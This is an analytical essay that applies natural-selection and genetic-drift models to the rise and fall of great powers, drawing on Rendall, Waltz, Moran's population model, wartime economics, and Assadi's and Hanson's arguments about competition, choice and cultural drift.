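In 1952 the economist Edith Penrose raised an objection to Alchian's theory of firms that also applies to states. Darwin started from the fact that more organisms are born than can survive. Penrose pointed out that nothing about how people start firms guarantees such a surplus, so competition may not be severe enough to leave only the best adapted. Rendall agrees and considers the objection even stronger for states, whose births have far outnumbered their deaths. But places at the top are scarce however many states there are, so competition for influence can be severe even when survival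 is easy.

Expected influence is also supposed to cover reproduction, which Alchian and Waltz neglected. Rendall distinguishes between a state's "babies", such as the colonies it founds, and its "students", the existing states that copy it. He thinks students matter more, because a great power's babies seldom become great powers. The only exception he considers indisputable is the United States, Britain's baby. Britain's many other former colonies make it very successful by number of offspring, but they add much less to its success as measured by expected influence.

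States can overtake those they copy. Nationalism helped Napoleon's France conquer half of Europe, but Germany copied it, united and then overtook France. Rendall concludes that nationalism both increased and decreased French influence. He compares it to a trait that makes an animal more likely to die but helps its offspring carry the trait on, since natural selection is ultimately about which traits spread.

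Selection among states can work only if their traits last. If states changed their habits every few years, no habit would give them a consistent advantage. Genes provide this continuity in biology. Among states, Rendall attributes it to lasting material resources and to strategic culture, by which he means a country's beliefs and preferences about international relations, together with the institutions that preserve them. For example, a general staff that trains its own successors can pass on a belief in attack long after the officers who first held it have died.

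Rendall treats fitness as a propensity, which can differ from the result. If a lion happens to catch the faster of two gazelles, the slower one was not fitter. Likewise, a state that gains influence once through luck is not fitter as a result. Rendall uses this distinction to answer a possible objection that the definition is circular because it makes the most influential states the fittest, whatever they are like.

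This answers the logical objection but leaves a practical one. To show that a state had high expected influence, we need evidence other than the influence it later had. Rendall accepts that different traits make states fit in different cases and that researchers often identify those traits by looking for the best explanation of what happened. Such a search will nearly always find some trait that the winner had. It would be more convincing to pick the traits first, rank the states of 1700 by them, and then check which states gained influence.

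### Why Prussia rose and Sweden did not

Rendall uses Sweden and Prussia to show how far safety and influence can diverge. Sweden was one of Europe's great powers in the seventeenth century, but it then stopped competing and, in his account, enjoyed three centuries of relative tranquillity. Prussia gained great influence and united Germany in 1871. Germany then twice tried to dominate Europe, and after the second attempt the countries that defeated it divided it. Whether a government would do better to copy Sweden or Prussia depends on whether it wants security or influence.

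Rendall cites Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, as someone who did not put security first. In 1911, during a crisis over Morocco, Moltke complained that unless Germany took a stronger stand, it would be left to make money in peace and its people would turn into "ninnies". Rendall thinks such views helped Prussia rise over the centuries. He admits that calling the Kaiser's Germany fitter than Sweden may sound perverse, but says this is because we associate fitness with well-being.

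Sweden's history doesn't fit this contrast neatly. King Charles XII invaded Russia in 1708 and lost his army at Poltava the next year. Sweden attacked Russia again in 1741 and 1788 without recovering its old position, and Russia took Finland from it in 1809. Its long peace began only in 1814. For a century after Poltava, Sweden's rulers took large risks for influence, much as Prussia's did, so the two states differed more in the results of those risks than in their rulers' willingness to take them.

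It is also unclear whether Prussia owed its rise to a lasting trait. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, regards the three wars that Otto von Bismarck started between 1864 and 1870 as sound strategy, because the Germany they created was more powerful than the Prussia it replaced. In Keohane's collection, Waltz treats Bismarck as an exceptionally skilled statesman who overcame constraints that would have stopped a less able one. If Prussia rose because one man calculated well, the cause of its success cannot be passed on as a strategic culture can. Cederman's team also raised the possibility, based on earlier wars, that each conquest helped pay for the next.

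Penrose also had a wider objection to biological analogies in economics, which was that they leave out conscious motives such as an entrepreneur's pursuit of profit. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* explains that she rejected the analogies partly for this reason, although she became less critical later in life. Rendall can reply that his theory makes no assumption about motives. It predicts only that great powers will behave as if they were pursuing influence, whether their leaders want influence, glory or the triumph of their religion. But if leaders plan their country's rise and change the plan when it stops working, the result comes from deliberate choice and owes little to selection.

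Germany's behavior after 1945 makes it harder to believe that strategic culture is stable. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor expected Germany to make another bid for supremacy, and when it did not, he concluded that the Germans had changed their national character. Waltz, in Keohane's collection, thought the main cause was Germany's loss of great-power status. If he is right, a state's rank shapes its ambition, which is the reverse of what Rendall's argument requires. Taylor's explanation does not help Rendall either, because a national character that can change so much within a generation is too unstable to serve well as an equivalent of genes.

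Waltz's remarks on Japan fit Rendall's argument better. Waltz wrote in 1986 that Japan could become a great power again but lacked the inclination, so a country's position did not entirely determine what it wanted. He also said that states decide whether the effort to rise is worthwhile.

Whether Prussia counts as a success also depends on when its influence is measured. Rendall holds that extreme nationalism raised the influence of Germany and Japan in the 1930s and later reduced it by uniting other countries against them. Both can be true, but a theory that allows any trait to be fit in the short run and unfit in the long run is compatible with almost any rise and fall. Testing it would require choosing the period in advance.

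### Gambling and the top table

Rendall compares great-power politics to the casino at Monte Carlo. A visitor can explain the high stakes at the top tables without knowing the players' motives, because only people willing to bet heavily get to play there. The comparison explains why great powers might be reckless, but it doesn't show that recklessness helps the average state. Everyone who has won a fortune at a casino gambled, yet gambling makes the average visitor poorer because the odds favour the house.

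Rendall defines fitness as expected influence, which is an average over winners and losers, so a taste for gambling could make states less fit even if every great power had it. Suppose there are 100 states with one unit of influence each. Fifty are cautious and keep their unit. The other fifty gamble, and one in ten wins while the rest lose everything. The table compares two possible prizes.

| | Winners end with 8 units | Winners end with 12 units |
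|---|---|---|
| Expected influence of a cautious state | 1 | 1 |
| Expected influence of a gambler | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| The five most influential states | All gamblers | All gamblers |
| Gamblers' share of all influence (50% at first) | 44% | 55% |

Selection works against gambling in the first case and for it in the second. A historian who studied only the five great powers would see the same thing in both. This matters because most of the cases Rendall discusses are states that had already risen. He includes failures, such as imperial Japan, but these too had first become great powers. Telling the two cases apart requires studying states that gambled early and never rose, such as Paraguay, which fought Brazil and Argentina in the 1860s and was ruined.

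Studying how great powers behave cannot show whether expansion improved their chances of becoming great powers. *Immoderate greatness* (Onea, 2016) examines when and how often great powers are likely to follow a strategy of restraint. If restraint turned out to be rare, that would support the separate prediction that great powers are expansionist.

### Whether gaining influence is reproduction

When Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, the share of Europe under Prussian institutions grew, but no new state appeared. This counts as selection if states are weighted by size, as economists weight firms, but Godfrey-Smith's standard also requires reproduction. Rendall says his argument is strictly an analogy, so it does not have to meet that standard. For the same reason, his theory, even if true, would not show that states undergo natural selection in the biologist's sense.

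His students raise a different difficulty, because copying multiplies practices, not states. Rendall accepts following the trait instead of the state, but expected influence is then the wrong measure, because a state can have great influence without anyone copying it. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led Sweden to join NATO two years later, after two centuries outside military alliances. If influence includes unintended effects, Russia had enormous influence on Sweden, but it did not make Sweden more like Russia.

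Weighting states by influence also shrinks the effective population. Economists measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. Suppose five great powers each have 16 percent of the world's influence and 190 other states divide the remaining 20 percent equally. The squares add up to about 0.128, so the 195 states count as roughly eight equal ones. Rendall wants the great powers to dominate the calculation because they dominate world politics. But he also says that his theory, like Darwin's, explains populations and not individuals, and in such a small effective population, chance can easily decide which traits prevail.

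### Selection inside states

Great powers often unite against an aggressor, which is puzzling if they behave as if they wanted influence, because joining the aggressor and sharing the spoils would often be the better gamble. Rendall explains this by a second process of selection, among the leaders within each state. Leaders stay in office by pleasing the people whose support they need. Most people value what they already have above what they might gain, and they can die in a war that their state survives. They therefore tend to reward leaders who keep them safe, although competition between states does not reward safety in the same way.

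Lewontin described the same conflict between levels in mice, and Rendall argues that Waltz overlooked it. Waltz expected leaders to protect their country even at the expense of their own careers. He dismissed the fear that domestic pressure would push new nuclear states into reckless policies, because he thought a ruler like Saddam Hussein was a hardy political survivor who would not commit suicide. Rendall replies that if supporters at home demand risks, the leaders who take those risks will be the ones who survive politically.

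Selection can also favor the same trait at both levels. In the early nineteenth century, nationalism made states stronger but threatened the legitimacy of ruling dynasties, so monarchs kept nationalists away from power. By the end of the century, governments had learned to use nationalism, which helped politicians at home as well as states abroad. Rendall links this change to the intense rivalry that ended in two world wars.

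The Price equation can show how selection between states combines with change within them. Suppose two states have equal influence, and expansionists hold 80 percent of the leading posts in one and 20 percent in the other, an average of 50 percent. The more expansionist state's influence then grows by a fifth, while voters in both states replace a tenth of the expansionists with cautious leaders. Selection between the states adds 2.7 points to the influence-weighted average, but change within them subtracts 5.3, leaving expansionists with about 47 percent of posts. The result would be the same if the replaced leaders had instead stayed in office and become cautious.

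Rendall thinks the spread of democracy has strengthened the pressure for caution. Citizens of a democracy die in its wars and pay for them through taxes, so they tend to oppose war unless the enemy is weak or the war seems essential to their security. He uses this to explain why the democracies of western and central Europe did not return to intense rivalry after the Cold War, as Mearsheimer had predicted they would. He argues that nuclear weapons might explain why these countries did not fight, but not why they avoided threats and brinkmanship. However, most of them were also allies of the United States or hoped to be, which gave them another reason not to threaten one another.

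Rendall argues that democracies need not fall behind more ambitious states, even if they pass up chances to expand. His evidence comes from worker-managed firms, which give more weight to protecting jobs than to maximising profit, yet do not seem to fail more often than ordinary firms. They are rare because people seldom start them. Workers who share in the earnings have reason to work hard and to see that their colleagues do too, which may make up for the profits they forgo. He argues that Western democracies had a similar advantage in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union competed harder with fewer resources. If so, democracy may have increased their expected influence on balance, and the two levels of selection were not opposed.

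Selection among leaders is much faster than selection among states, since elections come every few years while great powers rise or fall over decades. It also depends on what voters want. Rendall's *The Sparta and the Athens Of Our Age At Daggers Drawn* examines a confrontation between Britain and France in 1840. Leaders on both sides were prepared to risk war to improve their bargaining position, but only the French left, including the republicans, wanted to fight.

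## Wars among a few great powers and how much chance decides

Britain and France stayed at peace in 1840, but at other times war has decided which great powers kept their rank. There are so few great powers that a single unlikely result can change the whole population. A country with a better kind of army may lose a war it would usually win, and if no other country has such an army, the better kind disappears. Population genetics offers a way to estimate how often that would happen.

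### Why an advantage counts for less among a few competitors

In 1958 the Australian statistician Patrick Moran published a model of a population with a fixed number of members, N. In each round, a random member dies and a copy of some member takes its place. Suppose one member has a new variant of a trait and the rest have the old one. A member with the new variant is r times as likely to supply the copy as a member without it, so r is the variant's relative fitness. Sooner or later, either every member has the variant or none does. The chance that it takes over is:

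(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

If r is 1, the variant is neutral and its chance of taking over is 1/N, because every member is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population.

The formula follows from the fact that the number of members with the variant, i, is always r times as likely to rise by one in the next round as to fall by one. A rise divides 1/r^i by r and a fall multiplies it by r. Because the rise is r times as likely, these changes cancel on average, so the average of 1/r^i stays at its starting value of 1/r. The final value of 1/r^i is 1/r^N if the variant takes over and 1 if it disappears. If P is the chance of a takeover, then 1/r = P/r^N + (1 − P), and solving for P gives the formula.

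| Relative fitness of the variant (r) | Chance of takeover among 5 | Chance of takeover among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (harmful) | 16% | Less than one in ten billion |
| 1 (neutral) | 20% | 0.5% |
| 1.1 | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 52% | 50% |

A variant with a 10 percent advantage is about 18 times as likely as a neutral one to take over a population of 200 states, but only 1.2 times as likely to take over a group of five powers. Its raw chance of takeover is higher among the five, but only because one member is already a fifth of the population, so the comparison with a neutral variant is the one that matters. Among five powers, a harmful variant does nearly as well as a neutral one. An advantage that doubles fitness matters a great deal at either size.

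The contrast is easier to see when two traits start out equally common. If 100 of 200 states have a trait with a 10 percent advantage, it fails to take over about once in 14,000 times. If three of six powers have it, it takes over only 57 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. If the trait doubled the fitness of those three powers, it would take over 89 percent of the time.

Biologists have a rule of thumb that selection reliably removes a harmful trait only if its disadvantage is larger than 1 divided by the effective population size. For 200 equal states, the threshold is half a percent. Rendall's theory requires weighting states by influence, which makes them equivalent to about eight equal states and raises the threshold to about 12 percent.

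Takeovers are also slow. Among five members, a neutral variant that takes over does so in 20 rounds on average, including rounds that leave the numbers unchanged. If a great power fell every 25 years, 20 rounds would take 500 years.

### Where great powers depart from the model

Few great powers have been replaced by a copy of another. Sweden kept its own institutions when it stopped being a great power, and no other state had to take its place, since the number of great powers can change. Europe had five in 1815, and there were two superpowers after 1945. The closest case to replacement was the occupation of Germany and Japan, when the victors oversaw new constitutions. Even then, the new institutions were not close copies. American officials drafted most of Japan's constitution, but Japan kept its emperor and has a prime minister who answers to parliament, as Britain does.

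In the model, r does not depend on the other members, but a state's advantage can shrink once it starts to work, because other powers unite against that state. The model also has one death per round, whereas the First World War helped bring down the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman monarchies within about five years. When several powers fall for a common reason, there are fewer independent trials than deaths, and drift is stronger than the formula implies.

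Deliberate copying reduces the role of chance, since a useful institution can outlive the state that invented it. Prussia rebuilt its army partly on French lines after Napoleon crushed it in 1806, and those methods survived Napoleon's own defeat. But rulers have very few wars to learn from, so they may copy features of the victor that did not help it win. For example, the United States Army adopted spiked dress helmets after Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1871.

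These are reasons not to treat the 24 percent figure as a forecast. The comparison between large and small populations is more reliable, because it depends mainly on how few members there are and how rarely one replaces another.

### How a small accident can travel upward

In *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries*, Jonathan Bendor and Jacob Shapiro argue that the small number of competitors is one of three features that leave war more open to chance than other kinds of policy. The law of large numbers, the rule that the average of many independent results lies close to the expected value, does not apply when there are few competitors. Suppose a new method works 60 percent of the time. If 1,000 schools try it, it will almost certainly work in between 55 and 65 percent of them, but if only five armies try it, there is about a 32 percent chance that it will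 fail in most of them.

The second feature is how armies are organised. Bendor and Shapiro argue that competition between states has produced tightly integrated militaries, in which a small shock can spread through the whole organisation. An officer's mistake can open a gap in a front and force several armies to retreat, whereas a teacher's mistake usually harms only one class. If they are right, past selection has made later selection more erratic, because the close coordination that helps armies win also lets accidents spread.

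Anarchy, the absence of any government above states, then makes the consequences worse. After a disastrous year, a company can ask a bankruptcy court to hold off its creditors while it reorganises, but a state that has lost its army has only its allies to hold off its neighbours, if any are willing.

Bendor and Shapiro draw on histories of the American Civil War, the First World War and Frederick the Great, among others. One famous accident of the Civil War came in September 1862, after the Confederate general Robert E. Lee divided his army during an invasion of Maryland. Emerging Civil War's *“Historical Contingencies” at Antietam* (2026) recounts how someone left a copy of his Special Order 191, which gave the positions and routes of his divisions, beside a road near Frederick. Corporal Barton Mitchell of the 27th Indiana found it wrapped around two cigars and passed it up the chain of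 command. The Union army caught up with Lee at Antietam on 17 September, and he withdrew to Virginia.

Five days after the battle of Antietam, Abraham Lincoln announced that he would free the slaves in rebel territory. British ministers, who had been discussing whether to mediate, decided that autumn to stay out. The historian James McPherson regards Antietam as one of the war's turning points and thinks the war could have gone very differently. A Confederate victory would have added a new state to the population, with clear inheritance from the United States, because the Confederacy had copied most of the American constitution while adding explicit protection for slavery.

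It is less clear how much the discovery of the cigars affected the war. The Union commander, George McClellan, moved slowly enough for Lee to gather most of his army, so the Union lost some of its advantage. The Union also had more than twice the Confederacy's population and most of the country's factories. A different result at Antietam might have changed the outcome of the war only if it had brought in Britain or turned Northern voters against the war before those resources could wear the Confederacy down.

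In the Battle of the Marne in 1914, chance acted through the German chain of command. As the German First and Second Armies neared Paris, a gap of some 40 kilometres opened between them. Helmuth von Moltke, who was in Luxembourg and poorly informed, sent a lieutenant colonel, Richard Hentsch, to visit the armies with spoken instructions. Hentsch found the commander of the Second Army pessimistic, agreed that it should retreat, and then told the First Army to do the same. Historians still argue over whether the retreat was necessary. British and French troops were already entering the gap, and if that made retreat necessary, Hentsch's visit changed little.

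Frederick's Prussia had the clearest stroke of luck. By the end of 1761 it had been fighting Austria, France and Russia for more than five years and was close to exhaustion. Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick and made peace within months, and Prussia came out of the war with its territory intact. Her death had nothing to do with how Prussia was governed. But with a weaker army, Prussia would probably have lost the war before she died.

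Such stories show that accidents can matter, but not how often they do, because historians seldom hear of lost orders that nobody found or of mishaps that cancelled each other out. To estimate how much chance usually decides, we need to know how often the side with greater measurable strength wins.

### Whether long wars average out luck

A long war consists of many engagements, so the law of large numbers can apply within it even if there are only two sides. Suppose the stronger side has a 55 percent chance of winning each engagement, and the side that wins most of them wins the war. The stronger side then wins the war 59 percent of the time if there are five engagements, 69 percent if there are 25, and 84 percent if there are 101.

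*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) describes a war that fits this pattern in its later years. Until the end of 1941 or early 1942, surprise, speed and skill let Germany and Japan inflict huge defeats on richer opponents. A war of attrition followed, in which the Allies could absorb mistakes and replace what they lost. In 1944 the combined gross domestic product of the Allied great powers was 3.3 times that of the Axis great powers, up from twice in 1941. Between 1942 and 1944, the Allied powers made at least two and a half times as many weapons as the Axis in every broad category of ground and air munitions, and five times as many tanks.

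The calculation about engagements assumes that each one leaves the odds of the next unchanged, which was far from true in the early years of the war. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 and could then draw on the French economy. Harrison estimates that in 1942, even with the United States and the Soviet Union on their side, the Allies controlled territory with only 1.3 times the prewar GDP of Axis-controlled territory, or 1.1 times without China. Economic size decided the war only because the war lasted long enough, and Harrison thinks it was largely military failure, not economic weakness, that kept the Axis from winning in this first period.

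The Soviet Union nearly lost on the eastern front in the Second World War. The Soviet and German economies were about the same size before the war, but the German one was much larger by 1942. Poor countries under massive attack had tended to collapse, as Russia did in the First World War and China did after Japan attacked in 1937. Harrison writes that every precedent suggested the Soviet economy would collapse in 1941, and he treats its survival as the main exception to the rule that richer countries hold out longer.

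He reports that in the First World War economies disintegrated from poorest to richest, with Russia first, then Austria-Hungary and then Germany. One would expect this if development helps a state withstand war. But three countries can fall in only six orders, so chance alone would produce this one a sixth of the time.

In *Who Wins Wars?*, Federle, Rohner and Schularick (2025) studied far more cases, using 742 military disputes between pairs of states from 1977 to 2013. To separate the effect of money from that of bad government, which can make a country both poor and easy to beat, they used changes in world commodity prices. These changes bring sudden gains to some countries and losses to others, depending on what each trades. They compared each pair of countries with itself over time, and the results held when they left out products for which a country might be large enough to move the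 world price.

A windfall worth 10 percent of GDP, relative to the opponent, raised a country's chance of winning rather than drawing by 3.2 percentage points. Only about a tenth of such windfalls reached the armed forces. If money affects victory only through military spending, an extra 10 percent of GDP spent on the military would therefore raise that chance by about 32 percentage points. One example is Libya, which prevailed over Chad around 1980, when oil was expensive, but lost in 1987, after the oil price had collapsed and Libya could no longer pay cash for Soviet weapons.

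The evidence applies only loosely to great powers. Only 1.4 percent of the disputes, or about ten, were wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and none of those were between two great powers. It is also odd to treat the result as evidence that strength matters more than luck, because the method depends on the price of oil having nothing to do with how well Libya is governed. The study shows that money helps states win conflicts and that a lucky change in prices can help them too.

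A model of attrition fits at least one war between great powers. In *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, Vandenbroucke (2025) found that a version with few parameters reproduced the overall pattern of shipping losses on both sides in the Pacific War. In his model, a war can end because one side can no longer fight or because it chooses to quit. Steady attrition makes it fairly predictable when a side will become unable to fight, but the choice to quit also depends on what leaders and voters will put up with.

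Gennaioli and Voth (2015) argue in *State Capacity* that changes in military technology made victory depend more on money, which gave rulers a reason to build stronger tax systems. They also report that Europe had 34 wars in the sixteenth century and 15 in the twentieth. Later wars may therefore have tested states' finances more reliably, although there were fewer of them.

Even if the side with the larger economy always won, war would select only weakly for good institutions. The Allies owed much of their combined size to Hitler's decisions to invade the Soviet Union and declare war on the United States, which neither country's government had arranged. Size also depends on territory and population, which other states cannot copy. Selection for good institutions would require institutions to explain much of the difference in wealth between states, which is more plausible for income per head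 than for total output.

### Drift is narrower than unpredictability

Biologists and philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as drift, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces the dispute to two ways of defining the word. One defines drift as a process in which heritable differences play no part in who survives and reproduces. For example, someone who draws coloured balls from an urn while blindfolded is sampling without regard to colour, and a small handful may have a very different mix of colours from the urn as a whole. The philosopher Roberta Millstein defends this definition, and for her, selection that happens to produce an unlikely result is still selection.

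The other definition counts as drift any departure from the expected outcome that comes from sampling error. Brandon (2005), in *The difference between selection and drift*, includes outcomes in his definition and objects that Millstein's approach leaves the vast majority of real cases unclassified. An example in Mohan Matthen's *Drift and Statistically Abstractive Explanation* shows why the outcome seems to matter. Two populations of moths differ only in size, and dark moths are fitter in both. Light moths are more likely to take over in the smaller population, and if they do, biologists attribute this to drift.

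Suppose a well-trained army has a 90 percent chance of beating a badly trained one, and loses. This was selection with an unlikely outcome under Millstein's definition, because training affected the odds, but drift under Brandon's, which goes by the outcome. The choice of definition doesn't change the Moran numbers. Brandon's is usually more practical for states, because training, money and terrain influence nearly every war, so hardly any war would count as drift under Millstein's.

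The process definition is still useful for separating the causes of a single result. Prussia held out until 1762 partly because of its army, and was then saved by a death unrelated to its army. Selection and chance can also act on the same trait at once. The biologist Maxime Lamotte studied more than 900 populations of land snails and concluded that camouflage favoured some shell colours, but that chance differences among the first snails to arrive also mattered.

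Some unpredictable changes are not drift by either definition. Few people in 1800 foresaw railways, which later helped large land powers move armies and goods. If those powers gained because railways made their size more useful, their gain was the result of selection in a changed environment.

Drift also requires variation. Prussia and Austria were both monarchies when they fought in 1866, so an accident on the battlefield could change which of them led Germany without making monarchy more or less common. And some surprises are simply decisions. Hitler's declaration of war on the United States was hard to foresee, but he chose it. (The economist Robin Hanson's term "cultural drift" is broader, and covers changes in a culture's values that selection has become too weak to correct.)

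To show that an institution helps countries win wars, researchers would have to compare the results of wars with what luck alone would produce. If countries with the institution won 75 percent of their wars against countries without it, about 30 such wars would usually be enough to show the difference. If they won 55 percent, it would take nearly 800, more than fifty times the number fought in Europe in the twentieth century.

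## Farming, nuclear power and national cultures: selection, drift or choice

Great powers have fought so few wars that luck could have determined who gained from them. Luck mattered much less in the spread of farming, which involved a vast number of small communities over thousands of years. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the spread of farming as his main historical example of competition leading to an outcome few people would have chosen. He contrasts it with the many countries that restrict nuclear power today and survive despite some cost to their economies. The two cases help show when deliberate choice can override competition.

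### How farming spread

Farming fed more people from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farming communities grew larger. When they fought hunter-gatherers over land, they tended to win, and the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

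Farming communities meet the conditions for natural selection better than most states do. A village that outgrew its land could send out settlers, who took its seed, animals and skills with them. Ancient DNA shows that most of Europe's first farmers descended from people from Anatolia, so farming spread across Europe largely because farmers had more descendants. Even if the farming population grew only 0.1 percent a year faster than the rest, its share of humanity would rise from 1 to 99 percent in about 9,200 years.

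People made deliberate choices throughout. A family might plant more because game had become scarce, and a band might start farming because its neighbours had taken its hunting grounds. But no one could decide whether humanity as a whole should farm. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and the result differs greatly and lastingly from what the most powerful actors would have picked beforehand. He excludes compromises among those actors, and competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election. An evolutionary future can be good or bad.

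It is hard to prove that farming meets this definition. Nobody in 9000 BC could have foreseen writing or antibiotics, so what people would have chosen depends on how much we imagine telling them. Assadi accepts that choosing the future takes a lot of knowledge that people may never have.

### Why countries can afford to restrict nuclear power

Assadi argues that many countries regulate nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He thinks that with looser rules, they could use more energy without losing working days and money to illness from pollution. He admits the example may be controversial. Reactors are expensive to build, so looser rules might save less than he suggests.

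Suppose restricting nuclear power cost a country 1 percent of its GDP. On Federle and his colleagues' figures, that might lower its chance of winning a military dispute by about 0.3 percentage points. Most countries seldom fight, and conquest has been very rare since 1945. The case therefore shows that choice can determine a policy when competition between states exerts little pressure against it. Countries might choose differently if the restrictions put their independence at risk.

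Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. One is that people may not always live as far above subsistence as they do today. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth, income growth must eventually stop, and population growth could then make people poor again. They would have little to spare for practices that put them at a disadvantage. This argument depends on continued population growth, but birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to replace the people who die.

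His other reason is that technology now changes too quickly for a "selective sweep", in which an advantageous trait spreads through a whole population. Suppose 10 percent of states have an institution that raises their numbers by 1 percent a year relative to the others. After a century, 23 percent of states would have it, and reaching 90 percent would take about 440 years. If a new technology reversed the advantage after the first century, the share would fall back to 10 percent over the next century. If technological change slowed or stopped, a sweep would have time to finish.

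The argument applies best to traits that spread through the births and deaths of states. Copying can be much faster, as when European governments adopted conscription and general staffs within a few decades in the nineteenth century. Some advantages also outlast many changes in technology, such as the ability to collect taxes, which helped states when armies fought with pikes and still helped them when armies fought with tanks.

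### The scale at which competition dominates

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed "military–economic adaptationism", the theory that military and economic competition confines societies to certain ways of developing and using technology. A society can depart from them, but it risks losing ground to societies that do not. Dafoe treats military–economic adaptationism as a special case of a broader theory of selection, which also covers cases where people's values determine which technologies succeed.

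He suggests that scholars who stress competition and those who stress choice can both be right, because they study different scales. In one country over a few years, the decisions of engineers, officials and voters may explain most of what happens. He expects competition to dominate over centuries and across continents, because it has time to remove or change the societies that decided differently.

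The interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* discusses how competition took away Japan's choice. From the 1630s, Japan's rulers kept out most foreigners and barred their own subjects from going abroad. The policy lasted more than 200 years, so a historian of the eighteenth century could fairly say that Japan had chosen its own path. In 1853, an American squadron arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. By 1873, the country had a new government and was conscripting soldiers.

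Even over long periods, competition constrains only the traits that affect its outcome. Assadi points out that many features of the world religions have lasted although they don't seem to be the most advantageous ones. Europe has been mainly Christian and the Middle East mainly Muslim for about a thousand years, while technologies such as the printing press and the railway spread through both regions.

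### Assadi's three ways out

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each allow people to escape competition. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. States could do the same by agreement if they could coordinate strongly enough. If defence had a strong enough advantage over attack, a community could live as it liked and ignore its rivals.

No state has ever ruled the whole world, and existing international bodies cannot force states to obey. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from those it finds trying to build a bomb. Assadi thinks one country could conquer the rest if its economy grew much faster than theirs. He notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent, and a similar leap by China or the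 United States could leave the others far behind. A world government would also have to last, and even one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that life on Earth has left.

Assadi borrows an example of coordination without a government from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one every day. They enforced the rules themselves. States have cooperated in a comparable way to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

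Agreements about military power are harder to keep. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 percent of the land. But the land would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. One proposal is that governments deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke a treaty. They would still need to detect violations, which can be hard. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked sound to experts but gave false results. The winning program could count an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

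Assadi offers the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a possible example of defensive advantage. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the continents but could not reach remote islands until ships improved. Such protection lasts only until someone finds a way around it, as happened to Japan in 1853.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable unless at least one of these conditions holds, its probability is at least the probability that none of them holds. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 percent chance that no world government will form. If none forms, there is a 60 percent chance that coordination will also be too weak, and if both fail, a 50 percent chance that defence will have no strong advantage. The minimum is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent, assuming that humanity doesn't die out first. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence that at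 least one of the conditions will hold.

The nuclear case raises a doubt about this minimum. Countries restrict nuclear power today without a world government or a binding agreement, and they can do so mainly because they are rich and face little danger of conquest. If competition stayed this weak, people could keep choosing practices that put their countries at a disadvantage even if none of the three conditions held, and 21 percent would no longer be a minimum. The minimum therefore depends heavily on Assadi's argument that competition will become strong again.

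### Hanson's worry that selection is now too weak

The economist Robin Hanson has almost the opposite worry. He argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, which are now merging into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures hardly ever die now because of peace, health and wealth. The conditions they must adapt to are changing fast, and activists win admiration for pushing through large changes that have little to do with adaptation. In his view, the main form of selection left is differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

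The Amish, a religious group in North America with large families, show how that could happen. They number about 400,000 and double every 20 years or so. At that rate, they would reach 8 billion, roughly the world's present population, in just under 300 years. Hanson calls projections of this kind naive but thinks them likelier than any other specific scenario. Assadi's argument about technology implies, however, that a sweep that needs 300 years of stable conditions is unlikely to finish.

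In *Culture-Oriented History*, Hanson ranks the causes of cultural change by how reliably they make a culture more adaptive. Direct selection through war, famine, disease and birth rates comes first. Copying and reasoning are less reliable, because people may admire the wrong models or pursue outdated goals. He regards the outcomes of conflicts, whether between armies or activist movements, as mostly random. His main example is the Second World War, which changed the world's culture more than any other event of the century. He considers both Hitler's rise and Germany's defeat "pretty random". Harrison's figures on economic strength make the defeat look less random, at least after 1942.

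Hanson argues that random changes to a well-adapted culture will usually make it worse, even if people have a weak tendency to accept the better ones. Suppose a culture has 100 customs, and 90 of them suit its circumstances. If changes are proposed at random, nine out of ten will be harmful. If people are twice as likely to accept an improvement as a harmful change, 82 percent of the changes they accept will still be harmful. The culture will get worse until only about two thirds of its customs suit its circumstances.

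By the same calculation, however, a culture that starts out badly adapted would improve. If only half its customs suited its circumstances at first, that share would rise to two thirds. Peasant cultures were adapted to farming by hand, high child mortality and frequent famine. Most people no longer live under those conditions, so abandoning the old customs need not have made them worse off, even by Hanson's standard.

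Hanson's "cultural drift" includes changes that a population geneticist would not call drift. Activists who persuade a country to drop a custom change the country without affecting whether it survives or how many successors it leaves. In the Price equation, this is change within lineages, so it is more like mutation than genetic drift. Activists also act on purpose and may push in the same direction for decades, while genetic drift by itself favours no direction. Hanson calls the result random because he thinks a movement's success has little to do with whether its cause helps the culture last.

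Nuclear policy can therefore count as both choice and drift. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, after decades of campaigning. The closure was a choice in Assadi's sense, because voters and politicians decided on it, but it may also be drift in Hanson's sense.

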